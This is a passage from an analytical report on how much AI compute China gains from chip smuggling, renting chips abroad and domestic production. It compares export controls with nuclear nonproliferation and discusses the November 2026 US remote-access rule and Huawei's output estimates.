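Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on journalists. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the Supermicro figures, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 100,000 chips. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as two governments recording goods shipped through a third country differently, but smuggling through Malaysia would also produce a gap this large.

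*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched for individual transactions and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough for perhaps 430 chips. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, and that most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. It counted only chips named in the documents, so its findings are good evidence that the trade exists but weak evidence of how large it is.

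Seizures are small too. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers, worth about US$13 million, at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure, reported in October. Together, the two shipments are worth about 1 per cent as much as the servers in the Supermicro case.

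### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

The Supermicro case has already led to a guilty plea. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Justice Department's summary of the indictment, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of these servers went to China, but they give a figure only for a few weeks of spring 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went there.

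Sun pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which adds that Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not show how many servers reached China. Grunewald gives one reason to think the number was large. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand, where the reported buyer is based, has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

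The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. This Singapore company, which rents out AI computing, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all of the rest by visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many chips it found there. According to Grunewald, Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

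Megaspeed denies smuggling and says inspections by Nvidia, the US Commerce Department and Malaysia's trade ministry found no evidence of violations (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). The ministry replied that it had never cleared the company and that its visits were routine (Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026). Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to count its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

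In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which cuts a company off from American chips unless the department grants a licence (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but contains no finding that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

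Jensen Huang had long denied that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's best chips into China. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed it was happening, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after learning that the company did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. McGuire thinks the hearing's most important purpose was to find out how many chips had been diverted, but Huang gave no number.

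Larger claims have appeared since Epoch AI published its estimate in April. Two people who know a Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to Grunewald. That is more chips than in all the cases in Epoch AI's database combined, though some may be counted in both. If the claim is true, much of the trade was hidden in April, as a low detection rate implies.

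### What nuclear smugglers sold

Nuclear smugglers have mostly dealt in equipment and designs. A. Q. Khan's network supplied centrifuges, parts or drawings to Iran, North Korea and Libya between the late 1980s and 2003. Libya placed the largest known order, for about 10,000 advanced centrifuges, and also received plans for a bomb. In October 2003 Western governments stopped the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its programme two months later. The network also supplied some uranium hexafluoride gas, but it is not known to have supplied weapon-usable material.

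Seizures of weapon-usable material have been small. The IAEA's database lists more than 4,000 incidents since 1993 in which governments reported nuclear or radioactive material lost, stolen or illegally traded. Only about 350 have a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use, and very few of those involve highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The two largest uranium seizures, in St Petersburg and Prague in 1994, were about 3 kg and 2.7 kg. Together they contained about 5 kg of uranium-235, a fifth of a significant quantity. Police in Munich seized about 360 grams of plutonium the same year, less than a twentieth of a significant quantity.

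Seizures reveal as little about successful nuclear smuggling as they do about successful chip smuggling. In most known cases, nobody had reported the nuclear material missing before police found it. However, Iraq, Iran and Libya all spent years and large sums trying to enrich uranium, which they would have been unlikely to do if they could have bought enough for a bomb on the black market.

### Why so many more chips get through

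A bomb needs very little material. The 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium in one significant quantity would fill about a litre and a half, so a single delivery could give a country its first weapon. A training run the size of GPT-4's needs about 10,000 H100s, and keeping up with today's leaders takes far more. Nuclear suppliers therefore have to stop almost every smuggled delivery, while chip suppliers can still delay a country if some chips get through. But chip smugglers have a much larger legal trade to hide in.

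Governments also keep much better accounts of nuclear material than of chips. In countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, plant operators must record the material they hold and measure it regularly, and IAEA inspectors check the results. For highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month. Even so, in 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant was short 206 kg of plutonium, or about 25 significant quantities, after 25 years of operation. Further checks explained all but 59 kg. Much of the shortfall arose because plutonium is hard to measure when it is dissolved in liquid or mixed with waste.

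Safeguards of this kind mainly count material, not the machines that make it. Khan's network therefore traded largely in goods that nobody was counting, and chips also go largely uncounted. Malaysia has required a permit to re-export advanced American chips since July 2025 but still requires none to import them, according to Tan. Nobody outside Megaspeed and Nvidia can say with confidence how many chips Megaspeed holds, and neither company has published a count. Inspections can also mislead. The Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors after the real servers had gone to China.

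In principle, chips should be easier to count than plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, almost all of them come from a few companies, and most sit in large data centres. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. On 16 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which should at least leave a record of the buyers. McGuire wants investigators to also find out how many chips went to each data centre.

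Epoch AI points out that selling chips the United States has banned is not illegal in China. Companies advertise these chips on their websites and in catalogues, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, so reporters can find and count the sellers. American investigators can catch people who divert chips outside China, but they need China's help to act against the resale market there.

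Since 2004, the UN Security Council has required every country to outlaw the supply of nuclear weapons and related goods to terrorists and other private groups, and to control exports of such goods. That would not stop a government from buying for its own programme, as Libya's government did. But a nuclear smuggler has only a few possible customers, all governments that intelligence agencies are likely to be watching, while a smuggler of AI chips can sell to any Chinese company that needs computing power.

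### How much time smuggling saves

If a third of China's compute came from smugglers, China would have had only two-thirds as much without them, a cut by a factor of 1.5. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, the delay formula gives a delay of about four months when China's compute is otherwise constant, and about two months when it grows 4.5-fold a year. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Epoch AI's range. It assumes that China had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from other sources, the number implied by a smuggled share of one-third.

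| Smuggled by end of 2025 | Share of China's compute | Time saved, compute constant | Time saved, growing 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 18% | 2 months | 1 month |
| 660,000 | 34% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 1.6 million | 55% | 9 months | 4 months |

Using the ownership estimate of about a million instead of 1.3 million would add at most a month to the middle row. Stopping half the smuggling would have delayed China by one to two months. By comparison, buying highly enriched uranium instead of making it saves about a year in the Naval Postgraduate School's model.

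These figures treat the country's chips as a single pool, but smuggled chips belong to particular companies and universities. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced to universities and research institutes would not help a company train a leading model. If most smuggled chips were scattered in this way, smuggling would have saved the best Chinese developers less time than the table shows, but if a few developers held most of them, it would have saved those developers more. For example, at the same rates, a company that got two-thirds of its compute from smuggled chips would lose five months to a year without them.

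There is little public evidence about who holds smuggled chips. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, even a list of the chips' owners would not show which AI companies were using them.

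The calculation also assumes that buyers had no substitute for the smuggled chips. Some would have bought H20s or Chinese chips, or rented computing abroad, so stopping the smuggling would have caused less delay than the table implies. But the table also leaves out how much ending the smuggling would slow the growth of China's compute. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling for 2025 is three times the one for 2024, although recent prosecutions may since have slowed the trade.

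## Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import or smuggle in chips can rent them abroad. The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan, and the company sends data and instructions and receives results over a network. This works because chips produce information. At the end of a training run, the company downloads the model's weights as a file. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has the weights can use the model without the chips that trained it, though they still need enough chips to run it.

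Fissile material has to be inside the bomb when it explodes, so a country cannot use uranium that stays in another country's store. AI chips can be rented and used remotely, which Noah Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, considers more than sufficient for training leading models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work. A few military uses do need the chip on site, and Tan gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples.

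### Enrichment as a service

The closest nuclear parallel is the enrichment market. Most countries with power reactors do not enrich uranium themselves. A power company buys natural uranium, sends it to an enricher such as Urenco or Russia's Rosatom, pays for the enrichment by the separative work unit (SWU), and gets back reactor-grade uranium. It uses centrifuges it does not own, much as Alibaba uses Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

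Renting chips differs from buying uranium enrichment in what the customer receives. An enricher controls how far it enriches uranium and doesn't sell bomb-grade material to power companies. IAEA inspectors keep track of the fuel in countries without nuclear weapons. A large reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which contains enough uranium-235 for some 25 bombs, but to make them the owner would have to divert the fuel despite the inspections and enrich it further in its own centrifuges.

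A cloud customer can train any model the rented chips can support and leave with the finished product, with no further step needed. According to Tan, cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, although they have the technical means to do so. Renting chips is therefore more like hiring a plant that will enrich uranium to 90 per cent and hand it over uninspected.

Suppliers of enriched uranium can stop deliveries, just as cloud providers can cut off access. In the 1970s Iran lent France about $1 billion to help build the Eurodif enrichment plant, in return for a tenth of its output. After the 1979 revolution France refused to deliver, and Iranian officials have since cited that refusal as a reason to enrich at home. But a supplier can withhold only fuel it has not yet delivered. In 1990 Iraq still had the reactor fuel it had received from France and Russia.

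### How much Chinese companies rent

Journalists have uncovered several large deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. Tan, who describes both deals, adds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly in Southeast Asian data centres. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia have become a key source of compute for China's leading AI companies.

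Tan thinks INF Tech has enough chips to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. Tan may be underestimating them, since their combined peak speed is nearly three times that of the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3.

Nobody has published a full count of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. When ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, none would say. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore estimates the total by simulation. It sets a range for each known cluster that Chinese companies use abroad, narrow where reporters have found a count (as for INF Tech) and wide where they have not. The widest range is for a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance share in Johor, Malaysia. The simulation also includes ranges, based on tender documents and press reports, for American, European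 and other Asian data centres, and a multiplier for undiscovered deals. The median estimate is about a million H100-equivalents, which makes renting the largest of China's four sources of compute.

| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
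| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models. Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two did not compare numbers until both had finished. But Corvino calls this method less precise than counting chips and admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The comparison also tests only the total, so the estimate for rented chips could be too high and another part too low.

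ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because signals take time to travel between China and a distant data centre. A reader objected that this delay should hardly matter. The reader is probably right, because during training the chips exchange data constantly with one another inside the data centre and only occasionally with the customer. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Some companies do take training data out of the country. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* describes engineers flying abroad with suitcases of hard drives.

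King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets upper and lower limits instead. For the upper limit, King starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents that the main chip suppliers sold between 2022 and 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and removing the compute reserved for American AI developers leaves about 11 million. After sorting through the smaller buyers, King concludes that about 9 million were available to rent. The lower limit, 670,000, comes from deals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit, if the reports are accurate. Renting even that much would raise the compute available to China by more than 60 per cent.

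In November 2026 Grunewald concluded that smuggled and rented chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". ChinaTalk's medians give a similar share of 52 per cent, or 45 per cent if King's 670,000 replaces its figure for rented chips. But the share would be 37 per cent if smuggling and renting were both at the bottom of ChinaTalk's ranges, and 70 per cent if both were at the top.

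### Why renting was legal

American export rules control the movement of goods. They cover a sale from the United States to another country, a resale from one foreign country to another, and a transfer within a foreign country. Renting involves none of these, because the chip stays where it is and its owner doesn't change. As Grunewald explains, renting was generally legal as long as neither the chip's owner nor the owner's ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. The difference between renting and owning could be slight. Alibaba reportedly rented chips from Megaspeed and also lent it money, taking Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral.

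The Bureau of Industry and Security could have forbidden such rentals as a condition of its chip export licences, but had not done so, according to Tan. Its authority over the service itself was less certain. According to *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the bureau arguably had authority to intervene if "U.S. persons" helped sell the services of a data centre in China running on chips bought before the October 2022 controls, but otherwise had no means of stopping the sales. The bureau's tools were weaker still for data centres inside the United States, because selling a chip to a company there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

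The Remote Access Security Act would treat remote access to chips as an export. The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised one.

Tan suggests the inaction may have been partly deliberate. American companies earned money from the rentals, and intelligence agencies could legally collect information from American cloud providers about their foreign customers. Washington could also threaten to cut China off quickly if Chinese AI became more dangerous. It could carry out that threat only once, because Beijing would respond by relying less on American chips.

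### The rule of November 2026

The United States used that threat on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule applies to the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later starts serving such companies with chips it bought for other customers also needs a licence. Officials decide on applications case by case.

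Morrison Foerster explains that compute counts as significant above 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 TPP each, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 would be almost three times the threshold, and Tencent's Japanese deal about fifty times.

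A run the size of GPT-4's would take 760 H100s more than two years. But the threshold is fixed, while the compute needed for a given capability falls. If that compute has fallen by a factor of three each year in the four years since OpenAI trained GPT-4, the same 760 chips could now produce an equally capable model in less than two weeks. The threshold therefore restricts attempts to match today's leading models much more than attempts to match those of 2022.

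Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster among several buildings. The rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one. A customer could still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and use them for small experiments or for serving users. Training one large model that way would be hard because the chips need to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites well enough for that would probably make them linked.

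Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which means losing access to new chips. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of past deployments significant but contestable. A two-month training run that began after the rule took effect could finish within the 90 days.

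The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows its users, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This matters particularly for ByteDance, which owns TikTok and runs both recommender systems and language models. A data centre can use the same chips for either, so someone will have to check which a customer is running.

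The same rule introduced the licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which applies no matter whom the data centre serves. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, but they still need a licence to provide significant compute to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against any government that tolerates evasion.

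### Reactions and doubts about enforcement

The rule affected business immediately. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a Korean news report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. A week before the rule took effect, the firm said in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that it supported some restrictions but warned that badly designed ones would harm American interests.

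Malaysia probably has the most to lose. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister there, expects demand for AI computing to fall in existing and planned data centres, and the effects to spread to Thailand and Indonesia. The Malaysian government said on 12 November that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips. Both responses appear in a Korean account of the rule, 박 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

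Some of the surprise in Washington was about who had drafted the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

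The bureau still has to enforce the rule, and Tan reports that Congress's auditors had already found it overstretched by its work on hardware exports alone. Cloud providers and chip sellers will do much of the checking, since they must find out who owns their customers. Six months before the rule, Tan warned that tenants could hide behind shell companies, disguise their location or spread their work across several data centres. The licence requirement also depends on what a seller knows, so a well-hidden tenant may not trigger it. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five and no way to measure success.

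Renting inside the United States remains possible. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad, and the rule does not change this because no chip leaves the country. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate such arrangements. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred other countries because American agencies can monitor data centres in the United States more easily, but a company that could not rent elsewhere might accept the monitoring.

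### What a cut-off can undo

A cloud provider can end a customer's access in minutes by closing its account, but no supplier can cut off access to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen or to uranium it has already delivered. In this respect, chip denial is stronger than nuclear denial.

The United States cannot itself cut off access to chips in a Johor data centre. It depends on the operator to do so, and can threaten the operator with the loss of future chips. That threat is serious for a company that wants to keep expanding, but less so for one that exists mainly to serve Chinese tenants. Such a company might prefer to move its chips to China. Smugglers may also be among the buyers of chips that operators are now selling, although a resale within the five countries or out of them requires a licence.

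The delay formula gives a rough estimate of how long a complete cut-off would delay China. The table uses the same rates as the smuggling table and assumes that China keeps the same 1.3 million H100-equivalents from other sources, plus the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled.

| Rented chips lost (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's compute | Delay, compute constant | Delay, growing 4.5-fold a year |
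|---|---|---|---|
| 670,000 (King's likely figure) | 25% | 3 months | 1 month |
| 1,026,000 (ChinaTalk's median) | 34% | 5 months | 2 months |
| 1.8 million (top of ChinaTalk's range) | 48% | 7 months | 3 months |

Companies that rent most of their compute would lose more. One that rented four-fifths of its compute and could not replace any of it would fall 7 to 18 months behind where it would have been. Replacements are scarce at the moment. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), Yang, a journalist at The Information, argues that DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by training at home and serving users with chips abroad. That would make sense under the rule, since serving users is easier than training to divide into blocks below the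 threshold.

A cut-off does not undo finished work. The customer keeps any model weights it has downloaded, any training data it generated, and what its engineers learned from their experiments. If it has published a model's weights, others have them too. It loses the chips it used to run its models, so it may have to serve fewer users until it finds replacements.

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so losing access to rented chips destroys only part of the work in progress. Suppose a company rents 10,000 H100s for a two-month run and loses them after one month. If it has saved a copy and owns 1,000 H100s at home, it can finish the remaining half in ten months, nine months later than planned. If the cut-off had come a month later, it would not have delayed that model. Cutting off rented compute is therefore most useful before a dangerous capability exists, when a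 government has the least evidence that it needs to act.

Washington can also restore access by granting licences, and might offer them in trade talks. Beijing can apply pressure too. When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. But even if access is restored, a Chinese company that has lost its rented chips once has reason not to depend on them again, just as Iran had reason not to depend on foreign enriched uranium after Eurodif.

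## Chips made in China and the price of computing there

The time that denial buys depends partly on how quickly a country can make the denied item itself. Kemp concluded that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Advanced AI chips are much harder to make, and no country makes them alone. Nvidia's chips need Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and memory mostly from South Korea. China is trying to reproduce every part of this supply chain at the same time.

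### The steps China has not mastered

Lithography is the hardest step. The most advanced machines, which only ASML makes, print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese factories use older machines that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is about 14 times as long. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines than one exposure allows. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors. In its 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI expects no Chinese replacement for EUV machines until after 2030.

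The next step is making the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage as both companies improve. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's dies work, compared with about 90 per cent at TSMC on a comparable process.

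Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. That is probably why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the previous Ascend 910C had two of about 665. Huawei could use larger dies in the 910C because many of them reportedly came from TSMC. In 2024 it had got around the export rules by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo.

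AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose sale to China the United States has restricted since December 2024. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply Nvidia. The main Chinese producer is CXMT, followed by the much smaller XMC. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not named the source.

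China is strongest in packaging, the step that joins dies and memory into a finished chip. Foreign companies have sent this work to Chinese firms such as JCET for decades. Export controls also do not cover most tools for hybrid bonding, an advanced method that joins two dies face to face through tiny copper pads. Besi, the leading maker of one such tool, made about 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the last quarter.

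Software is the last obstacle. Developers have been refining their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger, and users complain of crashes and poor documentation. DeepSeek could not complete a training run of its R2 model on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

DeepSeek has since made more use of Huawei's Ascend chips. It optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for them, and Reuters reported that it did some of the training on them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that this may not include pretraining, the most expensive stage. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

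Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips through its fastest network, while Huawei joined 384 in 2025 and plans to join 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026. Every chip in Nvidia's system can reach every other at full speed. Huawei cannot manage that across thousands of chips, so its larger system depends on software to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

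### A ban on servicing the machines

SMIC's factories still depend on foreign companies for maintenance. American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Both companies station staff in the factories to calibrate the machines and replace worn parts.

The MATCH Act would end this. The House version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (US House of Representatives, 2026), directs officials to list "chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines that China and a few other countries cannot make in volume at a comparable standard. American diplomats would then press allies to stop selling these machines anywhere in those countries and to require licences for servicing equipment in those countries' advanced chip factories. If an ally did not comply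 within 240 days, Washington would impose the controls itself, on the ground that the machines contain American technology. A summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, puts the deadline at 150 days and lists CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC as companies whose factories the bill would cover.

Some experts think foreign chipmaking machines in China would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. ChinaTalk doubts it, because most of the engineers who service them there are Chinese and could stay on at a higher salary. Spare parts would be a bigger problem. Lithography machines regularly need new lasers, which usually come from an ASML subsidiary or a Japanese company, though RSLaser, a Beijing firm, might be able to replace those suppliers. Chinese etching and deposition machines, which carve and coat the silicon, are already good enough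 for advanced chips, or nearly so. China has no comparable substitute for ASML's lithography machines, and losing them could stop its advanced chipmaking for some years.

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to attach it to the defence bill that Congress is considering this month. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the restrictions go "far, far too far" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). On 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). The House version would expire after five years, about when China might have lithography machines of its own, although ChinaTalk describes the bill as making the controls almost permanent.

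### What Huawei made in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will have the combined peak speed of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips with the combined speed of 23 million H100s. Measured by speed, Huawei's output will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent if Huawei's is at the top of Epoch AI's range and Nvidia's is at the bottom.

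Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei could get from each source, then how many chips of the matching type that memory would equip. The last column below is the number of chips multiplied by their speed relative to an H100, which is about three-quarters for the 910C and half for the 950. The rows add up to slightly less than 880,000 because of rounding.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
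|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half the chips don't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950PR probably has a cheaper kind of memory, similar to that in phones, which delivers data less than half as fast as the 950DT's. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a question, when a model processes the whole question at once and calculating speed matters more than memory speed. In the second stage, the model writes its answer piece by piece, rereading its weights from memory each time, and Huawei saves its scarce HBM for chips that handle this stage.

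The stockpile in the second row dates from the last months of 2024, when Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls took effect. Each 910C needs eight stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stacks and that 80 per cent of the finished chips worked, which gives enough for about 1.04 million working 910Cs. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used enough for about 760,000, leaving enough for 280,000. Memory smuggled in 2025 accounts for the other 150,000. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Without any foreign memory, the table's total would fall by about two-fifths, to 500,000 H100-equivalents.

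The figures for smuggled memory are the weakest. Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the result highly speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high if Downing is right that nobody in China was making it in volume by late November. Removing the 240,000 chips attributed to Chinese HBM would cut Huawei's total by about 14 per cent. However, the Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

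Huawei's output would nearly double the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and it far exceeds the licensed H200s they received. But if the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in 2026, China's share would still fall from about 5 per cent to less than 4 per cent, not counting imports or other Chinese chipmakers' output.

### The limits up to 2030

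For later years, Epoch AI starts with the number of silicon wafers that CXMT is likely to turn into HBM. SemiAnalysis forecasts 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, and assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 per cent as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

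The table splits Nvidia's advantage into how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute it gets from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives the total advantage.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
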